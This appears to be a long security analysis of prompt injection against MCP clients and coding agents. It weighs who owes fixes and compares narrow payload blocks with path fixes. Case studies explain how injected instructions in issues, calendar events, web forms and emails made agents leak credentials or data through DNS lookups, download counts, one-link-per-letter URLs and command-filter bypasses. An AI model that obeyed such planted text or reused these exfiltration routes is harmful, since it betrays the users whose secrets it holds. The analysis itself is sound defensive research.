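| Gemini CLI | 3 / 1 / 0 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Possible | Unknown |
| Langflow | 1 / 3 / 0 | No | Poorly | No | Partly | No | No |

The sandbox ratings come from documentation, not tests. Some of the safe grades also reflect the type of interface more than any security feature. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the deceptive-link test because they run in a text terminal, where the link's destination was visible.

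*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, a companion paper by Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), concludes that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because the clients didn't all run the same model. Cursor, which did worst, ran a mix of models on its default setting, and Langflow used an older Claude model. The fairest comparison is between Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue, which all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each stopped three attacks and only partly resisted a fourth, which was different for each client. This shows that the client affects the results, but not that it matters more than the model.

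Several of the successful defences were refusals by the model, so someone who selects another model in the same client may lose them. The grades also don't measure success rates over repeated attempts, and the tested versions are now a year old. The grades are therefore a poor guide for choosing a client today, but the list of protections is still useful for examining one.

A deployer can add some of the missing protections. Huang and colleagues recommend running agents such as Cline in a container or virtual machine, keeping files that contain passwords and keys out of their reach, and never letting the agents run terminal commands automatically. Organisations can also restrict staff to MCP servers from trusted publishers.

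Other protections have to come from the client's maker. A deployer cannot make a closed client check tool descriptions before passing them to the model, or redesign its approval window. The companion paper found that Claude Desktop and Cline included every input in that window, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen data could be out of view when the user clicked "Approve".

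## Deciding who owes the fix

A deployer who cannot fix a closed client has to persuade its maker that the maker is responsible for the fix. In four disputes from 2025 and 2026, researchers described a working attack, and the vendor replied that the behaviour was intended, that it no longer maintained the code, or that the attack fell outside its threat model. A threat model is the vendor's account of which attacks its product should withstand, so a vendor can accept that an attack works and still say it falls outside the model.

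### The case for each party

One reason to hold the platform vendor responsible is that it sets the defaults, so one update can protect every customer, including people who have never heard of prompt injection. When Anthropic stopped Claude's web-fetching tool from following links on fetched pages, for example, no user had to do anything. But the vendor does not know what each customer is trying to do, and a default strict enough for a hospital might make a coding agent useless.

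Tool makers provide the capabilities that an injection misuses. An agent cannot delete a table through a connector that has no write access to the database, whatever the model has read. A maker that enables write access by default also makes that choice for everyone who uses the standard set-up. In their defence, makers can argue that they cannot see why an agent makes a call.

The deployer can be argued to owe the fix because it chose which tools to combine. Vendors often rely on this argument. In an older edition of *How we approach security*, Anthropic encouraged Claude Code users to write their own MCP servers or use ones from providers they trust, and stated that it "does not manage or audit any MCP servers". This division of work is fair when the deployer is a company with security staff, but harder to defend when the deployer is someone who installed two connectors and saw no warning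 about what the connectors could do together.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that model developers, deployers, users and tool providers all share responsibility. In its issue brief, it expects model developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection, and it recommends sandboxes, minimal privileges, monitoring and audit logs for deployers. Users decide how much access to grant, which determines how much damage an attack can do. The brief defines tool providers but gives them no task, which is odd because they can fix many of these vulnerabilities.

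The best argument for sharing responsibility is that every layer sometimes fails, but this doesn't settle who should fix a particular reported vulnerability. The brief's suggestion that guidance be specific to each actor and the layers it directly controls comes closer to settling that.

### The confused deputy

David C compares prompt injection to the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

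The customer didn't have permission to access that file, but the compiler did. The compiler was acting with both its own permissions and the customer's, and nothing in the system made it use the customer's permissions for the customer's request. Only the people who built the compiler and the operating system could fix this. Telling customers to choose file names carefully would not have helped much.

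An agent is the same kind of deputy, but its problem is harder. Hardy's compiler received the customer's file name as a separate input, while an agent receives its user's request and a stranger's text in one sequence. When the agent then calls a calendar server, the call includes no reliable record of whose instructions prompted it. The server finds the user's token valid and returns the appointments.

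Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also describes a confused deputy problem in MCP that does not involve a model. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many clients to another company's service and sign in under one fixed identity. After a user approves the proxy once, the service may leave a cookie in the user's browser and stop asking for consent. An attacker can then register a malicious client with the proxy and send the user a link. If the user opens it, the service recognises the cookie and skips its consent screen, and the proxy passes the resulting authorisation to the attacker.

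The proxy is conventional software and can identify which client is making a request, so whoever maintains it is the obvious party to make the fix. MCP requires the proxy to show its own consent page, naming the client, before it contacts the other service. In an agent, no single component is as well placed to prevent the attack. The confused-deputy concept identifies whose authority the attacker used, but the party that issued that authority may be the least able to notice its misuse.

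### How MCP starts local servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. The client starts a server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output (stdio). MCP's official development kits run whatever command they receive. If the command does not start an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after the command has run.

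In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this as a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP. OX estimated that the vulnerability affected up to 200,000 server instances. The company also ran commands on six live platforms and listed ten products with CVE entries. It asked Anthropic to change the design. According to OX, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected", and said developers were responsible for cleaning the input.

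Most of these attacks were ordinary command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run a command the attacker chooses, and did not need a model to read anything. For example, the AI development tool Langflow let anyone who could reach its settings page configure a local server without logging in. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections in its interface, but its servers still accepted requests for local ones.

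Of the ten products, only the code editor Windsurf had an entry for prompt injection. Its agent could edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. OX Security describes an attack in which hidden instructions on a website made the agent add a server to the list without showing the user the change, and Windsurf immediately ran the new server's command. OX calls this "zero-click", although the victim first had to copy a prompt from the attacker's site.

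OX proposed that developers list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, the kit could block arbitrary commands unless the developer set an option whose name warned of the danger. OX argued that one change to the kits would instantly protect every project built on them.

Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, disputes where OX places the flaw. He argues that the kit relies on the product around it to check the command, and that the vulnerable products passed on commands outsiders could influence. He had just audited his own project's MCP server and found that this kind of attack did not apply, because the server never starts other servers. The security company ARMO made a broader defence, summarised in Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. ARMO argued that starting a local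 server is no more dangerous than installing a software package, and that developers should take the same care with both. Patch Day Alert called this "technically substantive and practically irrelevant", because the same mistake had appeared in one product after another.

The MCP project's position is close to Anthropic's. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already run code because the user started it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs such servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves. This is convincing for a server that the user meant to run, but in the attacks OX reported, an outsider chose the command.

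OX's remedy would also have done less than the company claimed. It would have protected only products that adopted the new version of the kit, and a developer in a hurry could have switched on the warning option. A list of approved programs can fail too, as OX itself showed with Flowise, another tool for building agents. Flowise permitted only certain programs and removed special characters, but one permitted program had an option for running others. A list of complete commands would be stronger, but people would have to register every server they write for themselves.

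Even so, when this many development teams make the same mistake with one interface, the interface is probably part of the cause. With little work, the maintainers could have added a warning option to alert developers that they were handling something dangerous. Each product's maker owed its users a fix, whether or not the kit changed. When OX published, three of the ten products had a patch.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that Anthropic refused to adopt OX's proposal, but the company had already handed over MCP in December 2025 and could no longer decide on changes to it alone. The new maintainers have not adopted the proposal either. Their list of changes for July 2026 contains nothing about how clients start local servers.

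### Claude Desktop Extensions and the archived SQLite server

Anthropic had a weaker case for leaving the fix to others in a dispute over its own desktop application. Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users can install with one click. In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported that they ran outside any sandbox, with the user's full privileges. An attacker could put instructions in a Google Calendar event. If the user asked Claude to deal with recent calendar events, Claude could read the instructions and use a local extension to download and run the attacker's code. Infosecurity Magazine reported on 9 February that Anthropic had declined to fix the flaw.

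In this prompt-injection attack, the calendar connector and the local extension both worked as their makers intended. LayerX objected that Claude let text from a low-risk source lead directly to a high-risk action. Anthropic said the attack fell outside its threat model because users choose which extensions to install and what those extensions may do without further approval.

The user chose the combination, but Anthropic supplied the model, the application and the installer, and one-click installation attracts people who are unlikely to work out what a calendar and a command runner can do together. A sandbox around every local server would break some of them, which is the same practical difficulty Anthropic met with Cowork. But particular extensions could be let out of the sandbox after a clear warning, so this difficulty is a poor reason for having no sandbox by default.

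The dispute over Anthropic's SQLite server concerned code that the company had stopped maintaining. Anthropic had published the server as a reference example for developers to learn from. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that the server was open to SQL injection. The flaw let an attacker store instructions in the database, perhaps through a support ticket, for an agent to read later. This prompt injection resulted from a defect in the server's SQL queries, which parameterising them would have fixed.

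Anthropic had archived the code in May and did not plan to patch it. Trend Micro was concerned that developers had by then copied it more than 5,000 times. Patching the original would not have fixed those copies, so each developer who had deployed one owed their own users the fix. Anthropic still controlled the page that later readers would copy from. Correcting the queries there, or at least adding a prominent warning, would have taken little work, and the "archived" label did not warn readers of the vulnerability, since it means only that nobody is working on the code.

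### The OpenCode sign-in flaw

OpenCode is Anomaly's open-source coding agent. When a user signs in to a remote MCP server, the server supplies the web address of the sign-in page. On Windows, OpenCode passed that address to a helper that inserted it into a PowerShell command without escaping it, so a malicious server could put its own command inside the address. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that this command would run with the developer's access. The same flaw existed in the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

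This attack does not involve a model, so it is only command injection. A developer had to add the server and begin signing in, but an attacker could take over a legitimate server or acquire its domain after the developer added it.

Pillar Security reported the flaw privately on 29 August 2026 and proposed a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Anomaly released a fix on 28 September, but Poireault (2026) writes in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that the company considered malicious MCP servers "outside their threat model", and it published neither an advisory nor a CVE. Its refusal followed a written policy on OpenCode's *Security* page, a copy of which puts user-configured servers and malicious configuration files "outside our trust boundary". In *The repository that runs code*, Santilli describes receiving a similar answer to an earlier report that opening an untrusted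 project in OpenCode could start a server named in the project's own settings.

The policy would be reasonable for a local server, which can run code as soon as the user starts it. A remote server can't do this on its own, and a user who adds one agrees only to send it requests and read its replies. OpenCode's handling of the address let the remote server run commands on the user's computer, so Anomaly's code crossed the boundary that its policy describes.

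Other developers had already run into the problem. The helper was a widely used package called `open`, whose users had reported the risk in 2023. Its maintainers had fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode was still using an older release. An almost identical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote servers, had received a CVE in July 2025. MCP's current guidance forbids clients from opening such addresses through a shell. By any of these standards, Anomaly was responsible for the fix. It made the fix but refused to call the problem a vulnerability.

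Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Code, with somewhat better grounds. Once a user has accepted Claude Code's trust prompt for a project, the prompt does not appear again if they switch to a branch containing someone else's proposed changes, which can include new settings. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes Anthropic's reply that running these settings "does not cross a security boundary", because the original approval covers whatever enters the project later. Anthropic compared this to how Microsoft's editor VS Code handles trust. The user had at least granted permission to run project settings, but they may not have understood that it extended to a stranger's future changes, and only Anthropic can make that clear in the prompt.

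### What the July 2026 revision of MCP asks

A shared specification could settle some of these arguments in advance by stating what each party must do. The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification does this mostly for signing in. The table lists the main duties from the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) and *Key Changes* (2026). An authorization server signs the user in and issues a token, which a client then sends to an MCP server.

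| Party | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Name the MCP server it wants a token for; refuse to proceed if the sign-in service lacks a standard protection against stolen codes; check the issuer's identity when the reply includes it | Discard replies that do not match its original request |
| MCP server | Accept only tokens issued for it; never pass a client's token on to another service | Identify itself in each result |
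| Authorization server | Send users only to addresses registered beforehand, matched exactly | Issue short-lived tokens; include its identity in replies |

These rules make stolen or misdirected tokens less useful. They do little against injected instructions, because the user's own agent makes the call with the user's valid token.

The largest change for developers is that MCP no longer has sessions. Until July, a server could give a client a session identifier, which the client's software returned with each request. Each request is now independent, so a server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping cart, creates an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary input to the next call.

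Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". A researcher at the internet company Akamai had similarly told SecurityWeek that the draft made critical boundaries "entirely dependent on how developers implement them". SecurityWeek added that the protocol itself was not becoming more vulnerable, and Akamai wrote that the revision reduces or removes some long-standing risks.

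Part of this shift happened earlier or did not happen at all. A protocol is a document, so someone's software has always had to enforce it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), the guidance for the previous version, already addressed developers and server operators. The rule that a server must reject tokens meant for others also predates the current version. *Key Changes* does not list it, and *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates it to mid-2025.

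Kale is right that handles create a new exposure. The old identifier travelled in a part of the request that the model did not see, whereas a handle sits in the conversation, where an injected instruction could get the model to reveal it. But his claim that a handle obtained this way "is a valid credential" is true only on servers that don't check whom the handle belongs to. MCP's draft security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and advises them to tie each handle to the user who received it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, also tells server operators to check ownership on every call. If a server does this, an attacker can't use a stolen handle.

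An ownership check passes if an injection makes the victim's own agent use one of the victim's own handles. This is still a confused-deputy attack, even though the server has followed all the guidance. Neither side of this argument dwells on this limit.

MCP no longer gives GitHub's server a session to track, which also makes it harder for the server to enforce Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session. GitHub could issue a handle for each task, but a misled agent could request another. The client still has access to the whole conversation, so responsibility for enforcing this rule has shifted towards the client's maker.

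In other respects, the revision gives tool makers and deployers more control. A server can now pause a call and ask the user to confirm it without keeping a connection open. Supabase's head of product told the Model Context Protocol project that its tools could use this to ask before running a query that deletes data. Requests also carry the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block particular tools without reading the full message. The claim that duties moved to developers is about half right, because developers who keep state have a new check to write, but most others already had their duties.

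### Four tests for assigning a fix

The disputes above suggest four questions to ask about any report:

1. Who can remove a step from the injection path?
2. Whose default opened that step?
3. Who can reach the people affected?
4. Who can act without breaking legitimate use?

These tests describe good practice, and a statute may assign a duty to someone else. The Windsurf attack is a useful case to apply them to, because it involved prompt injection and three parties could each have done something about it.

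| Test | Windsurf's maker | MCP's maintainers | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can remove a step | Yes: stop the agent from editing the server list, or ask before starting a new server | Partly: restrict which commands the kit runs | Partly: run Windsurf in a virtual machine, which contains the damage |
| Set the default | Yes: the editor saved the change unseen and ran the command at once | Yes: the kit runs any command | No |
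| Can reach those affected | Yes, with an update | Only through developers, who must then update their products | Only themselves |
| Can avoid breaking legitimate use | Yes: one more question when a server is added | With difficulty, since many people run servers of their own | At the cost of some set-up and access to other programs |

Windsurf's maker comes first in every row. MCP's guidance also supports making the client's maker responsible, since it requires a client that offers one-click set-up of local servers to show the exact command and get approval before running it. People rarely add servers, so they are more likely to read this prompt than the routine ones. Denying the agent any access to the file would be safer still. OX's table nevertheless listed the flaw as reported but unpatched.

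The tests conflict more when applied to all ten of OX's products. The reach test then favours a fix by the MCP maintainers, because all of those developers use their kit in some form. But the individual makers know which commands their own users need, so the legitimate-use test favours leaving the fix to them. A warning option in the kit fits both results better than a compulsory list does, and each maker would still have to repair its own product.

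Anthropic wrote the flaw in the SQLite server but could not reach the people running it. Only the developers who had copied the code could fix their copies, and some may not have known about it. Those developers should make the repair, but assigning it to them achieves little unless somebody tells them about the flaw. The original publisher is the natural choice to do so, because readers of the code will look to it first.

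The first and last tests conflict in the case of Claude Desktop Extensions. A user could have closed the path that day by removing either extension, but would have lost a feature they had installed on purpose. Anthropic could have closed it for everyone with a sandbox, but that would have broken the extensions that need wider access. The vendor is usually the better candidate when the alternative is for many users to each give up something they want, because it can build a system of exceptions once and has the knowledge to do it. Until the vendor finishes that work, only the user can close the path.

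A practical rule for such conflicts is to assign the lasting repair separately from the interim protection. Whoever can remove the step the attack depends on with the least disruption to legitimate use should make the repair. The interim protection, which may be no more than switching off a feature or publishing a warning, should come from whoever can reach users soonest. Defaults matter most when two parties could make the repair equally well, in which case the one whose default made the attack possible should act first. They also matter when a vendor says that users accepted the risk, because users cannot accept a setting that nobody showed them.

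## Choosing between blocking a payload and closing the path

Whoever makes the repair still has to decide how much to change. A payload block recognises or refuses particular attack texts or commands but leaves the injection path open, whereas a path fix closes a step of that path. Vendors call both of them fixes, and they look much the same on the day of release because either one stops the researcher's demonstration from working.

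### Five fixes, from narrowest to broadest

The times in this table are rough estimates, since they depend on the product.

| Fix | Speed | Cost to legitimate use | What an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter a phrase | Hours | Small, apart from false alarms | The wording |
| Add a warning to the system prompt | Hours, plus testing | Small, though the model may become more hesitant | The wording or the pretext |
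| Forbid one command | Hours to days | Small, if the job rarely needs that command | The command |
| Restrict destinations | Days to weeks, because someone has to work out which ones people need | Tasks that need an unlisted site fail | The exit, by finding a permitted site they can use |
| Remove a capability | Minutes for an optional feature, months for one the product depends on | Everything people used the capability for | The route, by finding another tool that does the same harm |

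A phrase filter is most useful just after an attack is published, when people are copying it, and the vendor can learn from the filter's alerts that someone is trying the attack. But the filter will also block a colleague's email that quotes the attack as a warning.

A warning in the system prompt also covers attack wordings that nobody has listed, but the model has to obey it while reading text written to make it disobey. Fiu, the email agent that withstood 6,000 injection attempts, had about fifteen lines of such instructions. They may have helped, although the model's training could account for most of its resistance.

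When a vendor forbids a command, ordinary software enforces the ban, so an attacker can't get around it by persuading the model. The attacker can still get the model to use a different command that does the same job.

Filters, warnings and command bans are payload blocks. A destination limit is a path fix only if attackers can't use any of the permitted destinations, and vendors often get this wrong. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* summarises two examples from Rehberger's August 2025 findings. ChatGPT would load images from a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone can open a storage account and log requests. Codex's suggested list of approved sites included another Microsoft domain, where anyone can rent a server.

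Anthropic's own API left a similar gap in Claude's sandbox. Rehberger's attack and the one described in Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* both used it.

Removing a capability is the broadest of these fixes, but it isn't always the slowest. Cline took down its issue-sorting agent within 30 minutes of Khan's publication, and Superhuman switched off its vulnerable features on the first working day after PromptArmor's report. Speed is therefore only part of the appeal of narrow fixes, which also spare the vendor from telling customers that something they use has been removed.

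### What a command filter can't see

Many coding agents rely on command filters. The security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 popular open-source coding and computer-use agents and found ways past the filters of 10, a weakness it named GuardFall.

SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) traces the problem to a mismatch between the filter and Bash, the shell that runs the commands. The filter checks the text of a command, but Bash rewrites that text before running it by removing quotation marks, filling in variables and replacing some parts with the output of other commands. The command that runs may therefore differ from the one the filter approved.

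Adversa AI identified five classes of bypass. Some depend less on rewriting the command than on everyday utilities with destructive options, so a filter that treats the utility as harmless lets the command through. Filters did better if they split a command into parts before checking it, but they still missed some classes. Only Continue, which combines several checks, blocked every bypass in the test.

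The survey measures what happens after a model has issued an attacker's command. It doesn't measure how often an injection would get a model to do so, and a good model might refuse most of the time. But a command filter exists for the cases where an injection succeeds, so it is fair to test the filter by itself. The result for Continue also shows that a careful filter can be much better than a simple one, at least against known bypasses.

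When ten teams fail in the same way, the design is a more likely cause than carelessness. Adversa AI calls matching on text "structurally unsound", which is fair when another program will reinterpret the text. A sandbox avoids this problem because the operating system checks what a program tries to do after Bash has rewritten the command, so it doesn't need to predict what the text will become.

### Three responses to Comment and Control

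In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack that worked on coding agents from three vendors, who each responded differently. He first found it in Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's GitHub Action for checking pull requests for vulnerabilities. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to confirm it in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

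Guan named the attack Comment and Control, after "command and control", the security term for directing hijacked machines from a server. In his attack, the instructions arrived in a pull request's title, an issue or a comment, so the attacker needed no server. The agent followed the instructions, collected credentials from the environment it ran in, and published them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them.

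Opening a pull request or filing an issue could be enough to start the Anthropic and Google agents. Copilot started only when someone assigned it the issue, but the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so that person saw an innocent request. Guan (2026) notes in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that GitHub limits who is exposed by withholding secrets, by default, from jobs that outsiders' pull requests start, though some projects change that setting.

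| Product | Where the credentials came out | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A comment on the pull request, or the job's log | Forbade one command and added a warning to the documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | A comment on the issue | Added "guardrail prompts" to the system prompt | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent | A file in a new pull request | Called it a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

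Google's change was the weakest the vendors made. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's assessment that it left the threat unchanged because the agent kept all the same tools. The attack had also already defeated this kind of defence, since the researchers overrode Gemini's existing safety instructions by adding a section to the issue that was falsely labelled as trusted. More instructions may raise the number of attempts an attacker needs, but the agent can still access the key.

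Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could reach credentials. When Guan showed that it could, the company raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It then blocked the command he had used, which lists running programs and their settings. Guan says another common command reveals the same information. That is good reason to expect that the new version can be bypassed, though he didn't attempt a full bypass.

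He would have preferred a list of permitted tools containing only what a code reviewer needs. Such a list closes the path if it leaves out the shell. It takes more thought than a ban because somebody has to work out what the reviewer needs, but Anthropic designed the product and was well placed to do that.

Anthropic's documentation describes a way to close the path but leaves it to the deployer. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, quotes the documentation's warning that the action "should only be used to review trusted PRs" and its advice to require a maintainer's approval for every outside contributor. If a project follows this advice, a stranger's text doesn't reach the agent until a person has looked at it. But the project gives up automatic review of outsiders' code, which is probably the code it most wants checked.

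Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limit is defensible for a team that reviews only its own members' work, but awkward for a security product meant to read code that may be malicious.

GitHub had done the most beforehand. Besides the model's training and instructions, Copilot Agent had three protections that ordinary software enforced:

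- A filter removed secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands. The parent process kept them, and a command could read them from there.
- A scanner searched outgoing changes for access tokens, but it recognised only their usual form, and the attack encoded them.
- A firewall blocked unknown sites. It had to permit GitHub itself, so the credentials left in a commit.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that its staff could not reproduce. Guan then used the product's own code to show that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this theft. The company reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. It called the flaw an "architectural limitation", which is the most accurate diagnosis any of the three vendors gave, since the credentials and the stranger's text shared one environment. But GitHub gave no date for a repair.

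None of the three vendors assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Guan told Lyons he knew of users who had pinned their set-up to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* suggests that vendors hesitate because prompt injection doesn't fit the usual process for disclosing bugs. That explains little here, because Anthropic rated the flaw on the standard severity scale and changed its code in response, as it would have for any other bug.

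### When a narrow fix should come first

A narrow fix is a good first step when an attack could do serious damage soon and the broader repair will take time. Anthropic had such a case in January 2026, when RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, instructions in an issue could make the agent copy credentials into that issue. An attacker could then exchange the credentials for permission to change the project's code.

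Anthropic's own repository for the action ran the same vulnerable workflow. An attacker could have altered the action there, and thousands of other projects would have downloaded the altered version. Anthropic fixed the central flaw within four days and added further protections through the spring. It would have been hard to justify leaving those projects exposed for months while engineers worked on a complete redesign.

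It is better to keep a vulnerability report open until someone has either closed the path or decided, with a stated reason, to accept the risk. The usual mistake is to close the report once the payload is blocked. The vendor then marks the report "resolved" and the researcher has been paid, but nobody is responsible for the path that remains. The notice to users should also state whether the path was closed or the risk was accepted.

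A narrow fix can help an attacker if the code is public. Anyone could read the change to Claude Code Security Review, see which command Anthropic had banned and infer what it had been used for. The vendor then has less time to finish the broader repair.

A vendor that can switch off the dangerous feature without much harm should usually do that first and repair it afterwards, as Superhuman did. A narrow fix makes more sense for a feature that customers can't do without, such as reading issues in an agent that sorts issues.

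### Claude Code's successive patches

Elad Meged of Novee Security found three vulnerabilities in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. He presented them at Black Hat USA in August 2026, along with attacks on Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations. The vendors therefore couldn't blame a customer's settings.

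Claude Code originally put each command through 23 checks for command injection. Meged got past them with a Git option. As with GuardFall, the checker and the program it protected interpreted the same text differently. The checks treated the option's value as harmless text, but Git treated it as the name of a program to run. An attacker could then use instructions injected into a GitHub issue to run their own code and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials.

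Anthropic responded by removing the agent's access to the shell. This closed the whole path through the shell, because no wording of an issue could then make the agent run a shell command. But the agent could still use some read commands without approval, and Meged used those to get secrets out.

His last route used Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Claude Code's web-fetching tool had the whole site on its list of approved hosts, although anyone can publish there. The site publishes a download count for each model's repository, and a request for certain files there counts as a download. An injected instruction could make the agent request such files from the attacker's repositories, and the attacker could then read the stolen data from the public counts. The agent didn't have to upload anything, and its requests looked like ordinary downloads.

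OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which covers this route, lists versions from 0.2.54 as affected, up to the fix in 2.1.163, and rates the severity as medium (6.0). It also records that requests to the site bypassed the limits a deployer could set on which tools the agent used. Someone who had followed Guan's advice and allowed only the necessary tools would still have had this route open without knowing it. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, users with automatic updates already had the fix.

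Removing the shell closed a path, so not every fix in the sequence merely blocked a payload. But all three routes began with an agent that read strangers' text in an environment containing secrets. In June, Microsoft (2026) found a related problem in the same GitHub Action. Anthropic had shielded secrets from one of Claude Code's tools but not from another.

Keeping the secrets outside that environment would have weakened all of these attacks. Anthropic already does this in Cowork, where the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Doing the same in a GitHub job is more work, because some outside component has to add the credentials to legitimate requests. That component must also block requests that an injection has prompted, or the agent could misuse credentials it can't read.

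Google's flaw resembled the one Guan had found in Copilot. Gemini CLI removed secrets from the process that ran commands, but that process could read them from its parent process. This time Google made a much larger change than guardrail prompts. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google rated the issue 10.0, the maximum severity, and changed how the agent decides what to trust when nobody is present to approve its actions. This was a breaking change, so customers might have to adjust workflows that had worked before. Google evidently considered that acceptable for a flaw this severe.

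In OpenAI's workflow, Codex ran twice in a shared workspace, and the second run had more privileges than the first. An injection could make the first run write to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, which the second run then loaded as trusted. OpenAI closed this path by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs that no longer shared the file.

OpenAI made that repair in its own repository. It also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, but this doesn't separate the jobs in other organisations' workflows. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Meged advises them to "read the defaults, not the documentation", find everything the product labels "safe" or "pre-approved", and check whether a later step with greater privileges relies on that label.

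### Salesforce Agentforce: one form and three exits

Salesforce had a longer series of problems with Agentforce, its platform for agents that work with sales and customer records. All three published attacks used Web-to-Lead, a standard feature that turns submissions from a public web form into sales records. The attacker could submit instructions without an account, and the instructions stayed in the record until an agent processed it.

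Noma Security published the first attack, ForcedLeak, in September 2025. The agent put customer data into the address of an image on a domain that Salesforce had approved. The domain's registration had expired, so Noma could buy it for a few dollars and receive the data. Salesforce took back the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses in its agents' output.

That list restricted web addresses, but the next attack, PipeLeak, had the agent send the records out by email. Capsule Security published PipeLeak in April 2026, together with ShareLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

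In the third attack, SalesBleed, Zenity Labs again used web addresses, and nobody had to click on anything. Zenity reported the attack in June 2026 and published it on 24 September. Salesforce's control was supposed to redact links to untrusted sites. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity evaded it by using the domain name system (DNS). A computer has to look up a site's name in DNS before it can contact the site, and that lookup reaches a server that the site's owner can control. Data placed in the name therefore leaks during the lookup, even if no page loads.

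Salesforce finished repairing the redaction on 18 August. This was a sensible fix for the reported flaw because it reached every customer, took away no legitimate use and made an existing control work as Salesforce had said it did. The repair took between seven and eleven weeks, depending on when in June the report arrived.

But the form still feeds strangers' text to an agent that can look up other customers' records. Zenity's researchers requested company names and deal sizes in their demonstration, and they point out that the agent's query tool could reach accounts, contacts and more. They warn that any agent with these abilities "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

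After three ways to get data out in a year, Salesforce and its customers would do better to limit what the agent can read. An agent that processes a new lead could have access to that lead alone, leaving an attacker little worth stealing through an injection. Salespeople would lose the agent's useful check of whether the person's company was already a customer, but ordinary software could do that separately and return only yes or no. Alternatively, an employee could read each submission first, but that would remove most of the reason for having the agent.

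### Links in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic each had to stop their assistants from leaking data through the web addresses the assistants open. Each company first restricted how the model could compose an address, and researchers got around both restrictions in nearly the same way.

In September 2025 the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent collect personal data from the mailbox, add it to a web address and open that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from adding data to an address, so it could open only addresses it had been given.

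Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, published in January 2026, worked within that rule. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and the agent spelled out the data by opening them in order, without changing any of them.

The rule failed because choosing between addresses also conveys information. A choice among *k* links can give the site's owner up to log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. With 26 links, that is about 4.7 bits, or one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten requests. This is slow for copying a mailbox but fast enough for a name, a city or a password. Meged's download counts worked the same way.

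OpenAI then restricted which links ChatGPT opens automatically. Under the rule it described in January 2026, a separate index of the public web must already contain the exact address. The index is built without access to users' conversations, so it should not contain an address made up to carry one person's data. For other links, ChatGPT warns the user, who can choose to continue. Most public links still open automatically, but protection for the rest depends on the user reading the warning.

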